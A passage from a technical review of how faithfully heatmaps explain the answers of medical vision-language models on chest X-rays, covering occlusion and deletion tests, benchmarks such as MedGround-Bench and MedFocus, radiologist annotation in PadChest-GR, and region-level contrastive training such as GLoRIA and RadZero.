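Rank correlation also gives every patch the same weight. On a real film, a few of the 256 patches may account for most of the effect, and the order of the others is then mostly noise. A map that highlights exactly those few patches can therefore have a correlation near zero.

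### Insertion and deletion curves

Deletion curves give more weight to the hottest patches. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) removes pixels from hottest to coldest and plots the probability of the model's answer against the fraction removed. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early, so the area under the curve should be small. An insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should produce a large area.

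In the five-patch example, suppose the shifts add up and the probability of Yes is $1/(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin of $m$. Deleting patches in the order of the attention map changes the probability from 0.88 to 0.91, then to 0.90, 0.82, 0.57 and 0.57, and the area under the curve is 0.79. Deleting them in the order of their true shifts gives an area of 0.59. To interpret either area, researchers also need the area for a random order as a baseline, because some models lose confidence slowly whatever is deleted.

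*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adapts the curves to models that generate text. It divides the image tokens into at most 20 groups, blurs the matching parts of the film one group at a time, and runs the image encoder again after each step. This takes at most 21 runs, while a full patch-occlusion map takes 257. The method ranks tokens by absolute score, so the early steps can also delete evidence against the answer, which would make a good map look worse.

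The deletion and insertion curves can rank maps differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps score better on deletion, while spread-out maps score better on insertion because that test starts with almost none of the image, so secondary evidence helps. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image. On everyday photographs, *GLIMPSE* (2025) found that attention rollout, which follows the weights through every layer, did worse than raw attention on both curves. With up to 30% of the patches deleted, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.901 for rollout and 0.723 for raw attention.

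### What replaces the hidden pixels

Deleting a pixel means replacing it with another value, and any replacement can distort the test. A black patch at the edge of the lung, for example, might look like a pneumothorax. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that filling with the average value barely changes pixels that were already close to it, while random values can push the image so far from the training data that the model's output becomes arbitrary. Blurring removes a small nodule but can leave the size of the heart visible.

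Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant fill for deletion, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. For insertion they use blur, because an oval piece of photograph on a plain background might look like a balloon. Many results therefore combine two fills, and it helps to check which one produced each number.

The shape of the hidden area can also reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found, in tests on small photographs, that the outline of the mask carried almost as much information about the class as the whole test result. The black boxes that Lotfinia and colleagues put over enlarged hearts may have had the same effect.

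Masking can also push a model towards one answer, whichever region is masked. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the classifier switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. If masking shifts a chest model towards No in the same way, every patch will seem to support a Yes. A shift of the same size for every patch would not change the patches' ranks or the rank correlation, but it would make deletion curves fall quickly for any map, including a random one.

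Sridhar and colleagues correct the drift by applying a small linear layer to the classifier's output scores, trained so that a masked image gets the same prediction as the intact one. This takes little compute and doesn't change the classifier. However, the layer is trained to match the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, so it may also learn to compensate for evidence that the mask has removed.

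Another option is to drop the patch. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) does this with vision transformers, which process an image as separate tokens and can run without some of them. In a vision-language model, the patch has to be dropped before the image encoder combines information across the image, because after that the neighbouring tokens may still carry information from the patch.

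The simplest precaution is to test each region with more than one fill. *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs* (2026) measures each region's effect once with blur and once with the mean value, so that its choice of region depends less on the artefacts of either fill.

### Attention maps against causal maps

Sadanandan and Behzadan applied these ideas to attention maps from medical models. They tested MedGemma-4B as released and after two kinds of fine-tuning meant to keep its answers stable when a question is reworded. One kind was limited to layers 15 to 19, and the other covered all 34 layers. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-8B and CheXagent-2-3b, which is specialized for chest X-rays, and used the conventional classifiers DenseNet121 and ResNet50 as controls.

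Their first test compares the hottest 10% of MedGemma's attention map with radiologists' boxes on 637 PadChest films. The true box had the lowest overlap score, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for one placed far away. The pattern was the same after fine-tuning and across nine groups of layers.

The second test compares the maps with radiologists' outlines on 643 CheXlocalize samples. No map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its heat inside the outline, and the hottest point on Qwen3-VL's maps never fell inside an outline.

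Patch occlusion on PadChest is the third test, and the only one of the three that bears directly on faithfulness:

| Model | Correlation of attention with signed causal map | Share of causal map inside radiologist's box | Share of attention inside radiologist's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, as released | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
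| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

All five 95% intervals exclude zero, but the correlations are small. The negative ones are better read as showing no useful relation than as a sign that attention is lower on the patches that matter. Fine-tuning on 12,000 questions instead of 500 gave similar correlations, −0.115 and −0.145.

The share of each map that falls inside the box is more informative. MedGemma's answers depended on the marked region more than its attention maps suggest, so a radiologist who judged the model by its heatmap would underrate its grounding. Qwen3-VL shows the opposite pattern. Almost 20% of its attention fell inside the boxes, but only about 3% of its causal map did, so its heatmap would make it look better grounded than it was.

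LLaVA-RAD hardly uses the film, so its positive correlation is not a success. The 0.5% share inside the box would by itself be weaker evidence that the model hardly uses the film, because the important patches could lie outside the box.

Other attribution methods did no better on MedGemma. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared them with the size of each shift, ignoring its sign:

| Method | As released | Layers 15–19 tuned | All layers tuned |
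|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 | −0.202 | −0.253 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 | −0.178 | −0.238 |
| Gradient × attention | −0.243 | −0.189 | −0.258 |
| Winsor-CAM | −0.059 | +0.052 | +0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 | −0.208 | −0.281 |
| RISE | +0.010 | +0.009 | +0.009 |

The RISE row raises a question about the causal map itself. RISE is also an occlusion method. It hides random parts of the image many times and gives each pixel a high score if the answer tends to be more probable when that pixel is visible:

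$$S_p\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(p)$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the answer, $x$ is the film, and $M_i(p)$ is 1 if mask $i$ leaves pixel $p$ visible and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average share of the image the masks leave visible, and $N$ is the number of masks.

Both methods hide patches and measure the effect, so their agreement should be higher than 0.01. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely respond to random masking, which makes the RISE maps almost uniform. That may be right, and increasing the number of masks to as many as 1,500 did not change the result. But if the models hardly react when many patches are hidden at once, many of the shifts from hiding a single patch may also be noise.

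An easy check would be to make the causal map twice, once with a grey fill and once with blur, and correlate the two. If they agreed only weakly, no heatmap could correlate strongly with either. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and found no positive correlation with any of them. This makes the lack of agreement between heatmaps and causal maps more credible, but it doesn't show how reliable the causal maps are.

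The negative correlation also failed to replicate. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053. Only 7.5 to 10.5% of attention weight fell inside the radiologists' boxes, and only 27 to 33% of the maps beat shuffled controls. These results support only the conclusion that MedGemma's attention poorly predicts the effect of hiding a patch. The stronger claim that it points away from the evidence holds on just one dataset.

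CheXagent doesn't give access to the attention weights these maps need, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid parts of the image and measured how much the answer margin changed. They compared hiding the radiologist's box with hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference in effect was 0.038, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.100. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.568 when they hid the regions with grey and 0.692 when they used blur. The model's answers therefore depended on the marked region in VinDr-CXR, but the test didn't detect this dependence in PadChest.

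They attribute the split to VinDr-CXR's annotation style, which CheXagent matches. The two collections may also differ in their findings and box sizes, and the test can't separate these causes. Grounding measured on one collection may therefore not hold for a hospital's own films.

### The classifiers as a yardstick

If every model fails a test, the test itself may be flawed. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked for this using the two classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps beat shuffled maps on every localization measure ($p<10^{-4}$). They conclude that the problem is in the vision-language models' heatmaps, not in the measures.

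Their own figures make the contrast much weaker. DenseNet put 20.9% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines and the best vision-language map put 21.4% there, so the 22% ceiling that counts against the vision-language models applies to DenseNet too. DenseNet's hottest point fell inside the outline for 37.5% of samples, compared with 42.9% for the fully fine-tuned MedGemma.

Comparing each map with shuffled ones doesn't restore a clear gap between DenseNet and all the other maps. DenseNet scored 12.5 points above its shuffled maps in the pointing game and 0.074 above them in pixel average precision, but some MedGemma maps gained 17.1 points and 0.107. DenseNet is still clearly better than the released MedGemma's raw attention, which scored 7.2% in the pointing game, and DenseNet's average precision of 0.306 is higher than that of the MedGemma maps with the largest gains.

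The insertion test has a similar problem. DenseNet's map reached an area under the curve of 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. The gain of 0.024 is statistically reliable but tiny, and it equals the upper limit that Sadanandan and Behzadan give for the vision-language models' effects.

The study doesn't report a patch-occlusion correlation for either classifier, which would have been the most useful control. If DenseNet's Grad-CAM map had a correlation of 0.5, MedGemma's −0.098 would look like strong evidence against its map. If DenseNet also scored near zero, the test would probably be too noisy to judge any map.

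### Replacing the finding with healthy tissue

Realistic editing can remove a finding from a film without covering it with a grey square. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, on 487,680 chest films. They used it to remove one finding while leaving the rest of the film almost unchanged. RadEdit first works backwards from the real film to noise, then regenerates the film with a new description such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process".

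Two masks control the edit. The description steers the generator only inside the edit mask, and the software undoes any change inside the keep mask. The rest of the film can change slightly, which avoids a visible seam. The keep mask matters because the generator has also learned to associate chest drains with pneumothorax. An earlier editing method without masks removed the drain along with the disease.

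Such edits make it possible to test whether a classifier uses chest tubes as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. Pérez-García and colleagues removed the pneumothorax but kept the chest tube in 628 films. The real test set had only 16 films with a chest tube and no pneumothorax. A classifier trained on a collection where chest tubes almost always accompany pneumothorax was 93.3% accurate on real films but only 17.9% on the edited ones, where it usually still reported the removed pneumothorax.

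Poor edits could produce the same fall, so Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second classifier, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 81.7%, so most of the edits must have removed the disease well enough for a better model to detect its absence. They still warn that editing can introduce unwanted changes and that a fall in performance may partly reflect bad edits. Neither system was a vision-language model.

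### MedGround-Bench

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues use RadEdit to find cases where the marked region demonstrably affects the answer, and then test whether heatmaps find that region. They start with 6,170 questions from Chest ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR, such as "Is there evidence of atelectasis in the image?" Every question concerns a finding that is present, so the correct answer is always Yes. For each model, a question must pass three filters:

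1. The model answers it correctly.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit removes the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit edits everything outside the marked region, once with the prompt "No [finding]" and once with "No abnormality".

The last filter makes the surviving cases fairly convincing, because it excludes models that say No to any edited film. Pooled over the three datasets, these are the shares that remain when the model answers directly, without written reasoning:

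| Model | Answered correctly | Passed all three filters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.7% | 2.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 33.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.3% | 4.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.0% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 61.3% | 7.7% |

Gemma 3 4B answered more questions correctly than MedGemma-4B, but far fewer of its answers depended on the marked region in this sense. The share of region-dependent answers was twice as high for Lingshu-7B, a medical model, as for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on. Xiong and colleagues evaluated Lingshu-7B separately from the other six models, which supply the benchmark's 1,880 direct-answer samples. The two MedGemma models account for 55% of those samples. Another 2,060 samples include written reasoning before the answer.

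They then tested 11 attribution methods. The software keeps the highest-scoring 10% of each map, draws boxes around the connected areas and compares these with the radiologists' boxes. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the radiologists' boxes, and recall is the share of the radiologists' boxes that the map highlights. The table shows results, in percentages, for eight of the methods and for MedFocus, which Xiong and colleagues developed.

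| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDr-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attention head | 15.9 | 48.2 | 19.1 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
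| Asking the model for a box | 8.2 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 50.4 | 24.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention looks like the best of the older methods on ImaGenome, but it almost certainly gets its score by highlighting nearly the whole film. If the highlighted area $B$ contains the entire mark $R$, recall is 100% and

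$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|B\cap R|}{|B\cup R|}=\frac{|R|}{|B|}=\text{precision}$$

On all three datasets, its IoU and precision are the same apart from rounding, and its recall is 99.9 to 100%. A map could in theory cover every mark with a smaller area, but it would have to do so for findings all over the chest.

A map that highlights everything would score an estimated IoU of 39% on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDr-CXR and 23% on PadChest-GR. None of the 11 existing methods beats this map on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR.

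The IoU understates the result because the 10% threshold caps it on large marks. Precision is fairer to small highlighted areas. Plain occlusion reaches a precision of 60.3% on ImaGenome, well above the 39% expected by chance, and 22.1% on VinDr-CXR, almost three times the chance level. The best attention head is only moderately above chance.

Xiong and colleagues also tuned the threshold for three methods on 144 separate questions. Averaged over all samples, IoU rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the attention head, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. Tuning brought the three methods only to about the level of gradient-weighted attention, which highlights everything and scores 26.3% on the same average, but they highlighted smaller areas.

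RISE may perform better than its row in the table shows, because Xiong and colleagues used only 64 random masks per film, while Sadanandan and Behzadan used at least 320.

### MedFocus

MedFocus hides whole anatomical regions instead of small squares. It uses 11 regions, such as the left lung, the heart and the right clavicle, and four pairs, such as both lungs together. To find them on a new film, it matches the film's brightness pattern with that of a normal film whose regions are already known, and a segmentation model refines the result. It then blacks out the box around each region $c$ and measures how much less probable the model's original output becomes:

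$$\Delta_c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\!\big(0,\ \log p(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid \tilde x_c,q,y_{<t})\big),\qquad r_c=e^{-\Delta_c}$$

Here $y_t$ is the word at position $t$ in the output, $y_{<t}$ are the words before it, $q$ is the question, $x$ is the film and $\tilde x_c$ is the film with region $c$ hidden. MedFocus uses the region with the largest $\Delta_c$ as the explanation. If even that region's ratio $r_c$ is 0.75 or higher, MedFocus counts no single region as having driven the answer and returns the whole film.

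Suppose a model answers Yes with a probability of 0.90. Hiding the left lung lowers this to 0.74, a log-probability drop of 0.2 and a ratio of new to original probability of 0.82. Hiding the heart lowers it to 0.40, a drop of 0.8 and a ratio of $e^{-0.8}=0.45$. The heart has the larger drop and its ratio is below 0.75, so MedFocus draws a box around the heart. If only the lung had had any effect, MedFocus would have returned the whole film, because the lung's ratio is above 0.75.

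MedFocus scores much higher than the other methods overall, but much of its advantage comes from ImaGenome, which also supplies the 11 regions MedFocus uses. ImaGenome's annotations are boxes around anatomy, so MedFocus selects from shapes very similar to the reference boxes, while the other methods have to locate the regions without predefined shapes. On VinDr-CXR, where radiologists marked the disease itself, MedFocus has only a slightly higher IoU than plain occlusion (14.9% against 13.6%) and lower precision (16.0% against 22.1%).

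The results on PadChest-GR support MedFocus more strongly. The boxes in this dataset also mark findings, and MedFocus scores 33.0%, clearly above the 22.7% for highlighting everything. Plain occlusion is slightly more precise (44.0% against 41.1%), but MedFocus covers much more of the marked area. A radiologist can learn more from MedFocus about which part of the chest mattered, though occlusion is often more useful for finding a small lesion. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that MedFocus highlights an entire lung when the evidence is a nodule.

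A large black box also hides more evidence than a small one and makes the film look stranger, so the largest regions have an advantage. On ImaGenome, the left lung was part of the explanation in 75.1% of cases and the right lung in 73.5%. Since MedFocus selects only one region or pair, it must have chosen both lungs in at least 49% of cases. That choice may often be correct, because most of the findings were in the lungs, but it isn't very informative.

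To check for this problem, Xiong and colleagues compared the effect of hiding the chosen region with that of hiding a control region of the same size elsewhere. The probability of the original answer averaged 0.22 with the chosen region hidden and 0.57 with the control hidden. The chosen region was almost certain to show the larger effect, because MedFocus picks whichever region lowers the probability most. It would be fairer to use black boxes to choose the region and then RadEdit to measure its effect.

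Using RadEdit instead of black boxes to choose the region lowered IoU from 37.9% to 32.3%, even though RadEdit was also used to build the benchmark and might have been expected to have an advantage. This suggests that the unnatural look of black boxes was not a serious handicap in this case.

MedFocus results need more caution when the model writes out its reasoning, because $\Delta_c$ adds up the drops over every word and leaves out the rises. If hiding a region makes 50 of the 100 words in an answer 0.6% less likely each, the sum is 0.3 and the ratio is 0.74, which passes the threshold even if the other 50 words become more likely. Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus returned the whole film much less often with written reasoning, and they suggest that reasoning makes models use the anatomy more consistently, but longer outputs alone could produce the same result.

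### Redundant evidence and imperfect edits

Both studies can miss evidence that appears in more than one place. If either border of the heart is enough for a model to recognize cardiomegaly, hiding one border might lower the margin from 2.0 to 1.9, while hiding both might lower it to 0.2. Patch occlusion would then show a shift of only 0.1 for each border, and a faithful heatmap that highlights both would score poorly. Hiding larger areas or pairs of patches reduces this problem but requires more runs and makes the images less natural.

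MedGround-Bench handles several marked regions better, because RadEdit edits all of them at once. But the benchmark discards a case if evidence outside the marks is enough to keep the answer at Yes, so it contains mostly cases where the evidence is confined to the marked regions. It can't measure how well heatmaps work on the more than 90% of questions that its filters remove.

Some of those questions may fail the filters because the edit left signs of disease behind. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, two trainee physicians read images from which software had erased a finding. They could barely tell edited images from unedited ones, yet they still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of the edited images. The sample was small, the images included colonoscopy, ultrasound and MRI as well as chest films, and the software was not RadEdit.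 But if signs of disease remain after an edit, a model that still answers Yes may be right, and MedGround-Bench would count that answer as ungrounded.

The same result weakens the finding that strong closed models keep reporting erased lesions, because nine such models reported 41 to 62% of them across all image types, which is close to the physicians' rate. The erasures were cleaner in colonoscopy, but the closed models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on such edits reported 1%. Ignoring the image therefore still explains some of the closed models' false reports, at least in colonoscopy.

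As a control, that work also applies an edit of the same shape, made with the same software, to another part of the image and leaves the lesion intact. A chest-film benchmark could do the same. A model that answers No after both edits is reacting to the editing, while one that answers No only when the lesion is removed is using the lesion.

Even a heatmap that passes these tests on ordinary films may not be secure against tampering. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (ICML 2026) showed that an attacker can alter the heatmaps of CLIP-style models without changing their predictions.

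The vision-language models in both studies are also small and open-weight, with at most 12 billion parameters. Attention and gradient maps require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't make them for closed commercial systems, but occlusion requires only the film and the probability of each answer. If the system returns only Yes or No, researchers can still count how often the answer changes, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with radiologists' boxes.

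## What linking words to image regions requires

Occluding or editing parts of an image can show that a trained model ignores the region its heatmap highlights, but these tests don't fix the model. To link each phrase to the correct image region, developers have to design and train the model to do so. This requires text divided into units that each correspond to a location, image patches small enough to localize the finding, annotations for training and testing, and a training objective that depends on location.

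### One finding at a time

The sentence "Small left pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, no pneumothorax" describes findings in two regions and reports that a third finding is absent. One map for the whole sentence would mix all three, so developers often split reports into statements that each cover one finding. Each statement should keep the finding's side, location, extent and severity. If the training text omits "left", for example, it gives the model no information for distinguishing a left effusion from a right one.

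Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RadZero*, used a language model to rewrite the reports in MIMIC-CXR as short sentences, an average of 6.45 per study, with a structure such as "There is [finding] of [location]". The sentences keep each finding, its location and whether it is present or uncertain. But the template has no place for extent or severity, so RadZero has few examples from which to learn to link "small" or "severe" to anything in the image.

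Single words are a poorer unit for linking text to image regions. "Left" and "small" don't correspond to regions of their own, and some text encoders split medical terms into fragments. Boecking and colleagues show that ClinicalBERT, the text encoder in GLoRIA, splits "pneumothorax" into five.

Developers also need a rule for sentences that match several regions or none. In PadChest-GR, Coelho de Castro and colleagues allow several boxes for one finding. Thickening of the pleura at the top of the lungs, for example, has 333 boxes on 205 films. A sentence about an absent finding gets no box. The dataset leaves out diagnoses such as pneumonia, which depend on clinical information that isn't on the film.

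The rule for absent findings suits boxes better than heatmaps. To rule out an effusion, a radiologist checks the bottom corners of both lungs, so a faithful map for "no effusion" might well highlight them. On a normal film, RadZero's map is bright across the lungs for "There is no atelectasis" and dark for "There is atelectasis". A reader has to know which sentence produced the map, because a bright area can mean that the finding is present or that it is absent.

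### How small a finding the grid can show

The size of the patches limits what any map can show. For a film 40 cm wide and a round nodule 5 mm across that lies within one patch, the arithmetic is:

| Image and grid | Width of one patch | Width of the nodule | Share of the patch it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, 16 × 16 | 2.5 cm | 2.8 pixels | 3% |
| 518 pixels, 37 × 37 | 1.1 cm | 6.5 pixels | 17% |
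| 896 pixels, pooled to 16 × 16 (MedGemma) | 2.5 cm | 11 pixels | 3% |

The nodule is barely visible in a 224-pixel image. MedGemma receives enough pixels to detect it, but its map is as coarse as one from a 224-pixel image.

Park and colleagues trained RadZero at both 224 and 518 pixels with the same 14-pixel patches, which makes it a fairly clean test of how resolution affects grounding. The higher resolution raised the pointing-game hit rate from 32.5% to 50.6% for nodules and from 21.1% to 36.8% for calcifications. The rate for masses, which are larger, stayed at 76.7%. Classification didn't improve overall, so a developer who chose the resolution by classification accuracy would have no reason to use 518 pixels.

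In *PatchCLIP enables region specific contrastive health record and image joint training*, Bhat, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector from Siemens Healthineers on images of 1,024 and 224 pixels. At an average of 0.5 false alarms per film, the detector found 97% of pneumothoraces at the higher resolution and 50% at the lower one. It found 99% and 95% of pleural effusions, which are usually larger. Part of the drop may come from giving the detector smaller images than its designers intended.

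PatchCLIP did better with smaller patches. At 0.25 false alarms per film, it found 17% of pneumothoraces with 32-pixel patches, 36% with 16-pixel patches and 70% with 14-pixel patches. The 14-pixel version also used a much larger network, which probably explains most of its gain over the 16-pixel version.

### How radiologists annotated PadChest-GR

Finer patches don't help much if the annotations are vague. PadChest-GR shows how much work good ones take and how far radiologists still disagree.

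Coelho de Castro and colleagues sampled 4,000 abnormal studies from PadChest, a collection of more than 160,000 films from one Spanish hospital. They chose from the quarter or so of the collection that radiologists had labelled by hand. GPT-4 extracted the sentences about single findings, translated them into English and linked them to the existing labels. Fourteen radiologists from the hospital then completed the annotation.

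Two radiologists independently checked each study for problems with the image, the report or the list of findings. Three senior colleagues settled the 989 cases where the first two did not agree. Then two radiologists reviewed each finding and drew tight boxes around every area where they could see it. With normal films added, the dataset has 3,099 abnormal and 1,456 normal studies. It contains 7,037 sentences on findings that are present and 3,422 on findings that are absent.

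When both radiologists drew boxes, their annotations overlapped with a median IoU of 0.530. Two equal squares have that IoU when one is shifted sideways by about 31% of its width. If a test required an IoU above 0.53, one radiologist would fail against the other on half of these findings. A model that scores 0.55 against the official boxes may therefore be as good as a second reader, and small differences between models above that level may only reflect which radiologist's drawing style they match.

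Even that figure leaves out some of the disagreement. About 6,200 findings have official boxes, but only 5,242 have a second set, which suggests that in about one case in six the other radiologist drew none. The software selected as official the set that lay mostly inside the other, then the one by a senior radiologist, the one with more boxes and the one with a smaller area. It chose at random in the remaining 436 cases. The dataset also includes the second set, so developers can score a model against both.

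Diffuse findings fit badly into boxes because they have no clear edge. For interstitial and alveolar patterns, which can spread through much of the lung, the radiologists sometimes drew many small boxes and sometimes one large one. Both approaches can be reasonable, but the resulting boxes may overlap little. The instructions also ruled out boxes covering more than half of the image, since these would give little information about location. As a result, 11.7% of the findings have no box. Osteopenia, a loss of bone density, appears on 13 films but has only one box.

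Rectangles also fit long, thin objects poorly. A box around a feeding tube spans the tube's full height and width, so most of the area inside it isn't tube.

PadChest-GR has 498 films with cardiomegaly but only 10 with pneumothorax, so a model can score well on average even if it does poorly on pneumothorax. The radiologists also could not adjust the contrast, which makes small pneumothoraces and faint lung patterns harder to see.

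### CT, MRI and ultrasound

Chest X-rays have an advantage over other scans because large collections of them with matching reports already exist. The VGMED dataset from Liu and colleagues covers CT, MRI and ultrasound, but its boxes mark structures named in generated questions rather than findings a radiologist described in a patient's report.

Zou and colleagues point out that CT produces dense three-dimensional grids, which require very long sequences of tokens. Dividing a chest volume of 40 × 40 × 30 cm into 2.5 cm cubes gives 3,072 cubes, while 5 mm cubes would give 384,000. If memory for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, as they describe for pathology slides, the finer grid would need more than 15,000 times as much memory as the coarser one. A CT model therefore has to compress the volume heavily or process parts of it separately, and either choice affects what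 a heatmap can show.

An MRI examination produces several types of image, and a phrase may refer to something visible in only one of them. MRI also has no standard brightness scale. Ultrasound produces a moving image that depends on how the operator holds the probe, so a link between words and regions would have to identify the moment as well as the place.

### Why matching whole films with reports is not enough

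Developers often train without boxes, because reports are plentiful and boxes are expensive. The whole-image contrastive loss used for BioViL needs only pairs of films and reports. It depends on film $i$ only through the film's similarity to each report $j$ in the batch:

$$v_i\cdot t_j=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}v_{ik}\cdot t_j$$

where $t_j$ is the vector of report $j$ and $v_i$ is the average of the film's $L$ area vectors $v_{ik}$. (BioViL also rescales the vectors, which doesn't affect the point.) The location of each area appears nowhere in the loss. Rearranging the area vectors would leave every score unchanged.

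Suppose a film has four areas and the finding is in the first. One model gives the areas scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0 for the matching report. Another gives 0, 0, 0 and 8, and a third gives 2 everywhere. All three average 2, so the loss does not distinguish between them, although only the first model scores the area with the finding highest.

The loss can also reward the model for learning irrelevant details. Boecking and colleagues note that normal films are much more common than films with any one disease, so a batch may contain several normal films with nearly interchangeable reports. The model must still match each film with its own report and reject the others, so it may memorize quirks of the image or wording that have nothing to do with disease.

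Park and colleagues show how far classification and localization can come apart. They trained a whole-image method called dino.txt on the same data as their own local method, with the same image encoder, resolution and number of added layers. The table gives percentages:

| Training | AUROC, PadChest | AUROC, CheXpert | Pointing game, ChestX-Det10 | Pointing game, MS-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (dino.txt) | 81.6 | 90.1 | 12.1 | 17.4 |
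| Local matching | 83.2 | 89.5 | 53.9 | 83.8 |

The two models classify about equally well, but only the second has useful maps, so someone choosing by classification alone could easily pick the first, whose maps are nearly worthless.

BioViL trained only on whole films, but its maps contain information about location. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, in which each area vector depends mostly on nearby pixels. In dino.txt, transformer layers can move information anywhere on the film before the averaging, which may be why its maps are much worse than BioViL's. Adding a local loss to BioViL still helped, raising the contrast between similarity inside and outside the MS-CXR boxes from 1.027 to 1.142.

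### Local alignment

Local alignment compares the text with each area before combining them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *GLoRIA*, introduced a version for radiology that matches single words with parts of the image. For a word vector $t$ and area vectors $v_k$, the steps are

$$s_k=t\cdot v_k,\qquad a_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{s_m/\tau}},\qquad c=\sum_k a_kv_k$$

The model scores each image region against a word's vector $t$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to form a weighted sum $c$ of the region vectors. The training loss makes $c$ and $t$ more similar when the image and report belong together. GLoRIA sums this loss over the words of the report and also keeps a whole-image loss.

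In the four-area example, with $\tau=1$, almost all the weight goes to the area that scores 8, so the weighted score is close to 8. The model that gives 2 everywhere still gets 2. Local alignment therefore rewards a strong match in one place over a weak match everywhere. But the model that puts its 8 in the wrong area also gets about 8, because the loss doesn't use the finding's location.

A model can learn to link a word to the right image region if, across thousands of reports, the finding itself matches its name more reliably than anything else on the film. This fails when something else matches just as reliably, such as a chest tube, which often appears in images whose reports mention "pneumothorax". Training with a local loss also doesn't guarantee that a model's maps follow the text. McInerney and colleagues found that the maps from GLoRIA, which uses such a loss, barely changed when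 they replaced the sentence.

Later methods changed the units of text or image they use. According to the survey *CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2023), LoVT aligns sentences instead of words, both from text to image and from image to text. *RegionMed-CLIP* (2025) gives the encoder automatically detected crops along with the whole image. The crops add detail, but the method then depends on the detector to find the right ones.

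### RadZero

RadZero uses almost the same steps as GLoRIA, with three main changes. It matches whole sentences that describe findings, compares each film with all of its sentences at every training step, and measures similarity by the cosine, which ignores vector length.

RadZero's map shows cosine similarities instead of attention weights, so it can be dark everywhere if nothing on the film matches the sentence. In one example with fluid around the right lung, the model gave "There is right effusion" a score of 0.946 and "There is left effusion" 0.125, and the map for the left-sided sentence was dark. For another film with a right effusion, CARZero also gave the left-sided sentence a low score, 0.048, but its attention map still highlighted the right lung. These are single examples. Swapping left and right across a whole test set would show whether RadZero's maps reliably follow the side.

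Park and colleagues compared the models in the pointing game. None of them trained on boxes from these tests. The table gives hit rates in percent:

| Model | ChestX-Det10, ten findings | Effusion | Nodule | Pneumothorax | MS-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA | 36.7 | 52.8 | 15.6 | 14.3 | – |
| BioViL-T | 35.1 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 71.9 |
| MedKLIP | 48.1 | 67.5 | 31.2 | 22.9 | 40.7 |
| CARZero | 54.3 | 78.2 | 28.6 | 45.7 | 74.9 |
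| RadZero, 224 pixels | 53.7 | 81.3 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 83.2 |
| RadZero, 518 pixels | 62.2 | 85.7 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 84.4 |

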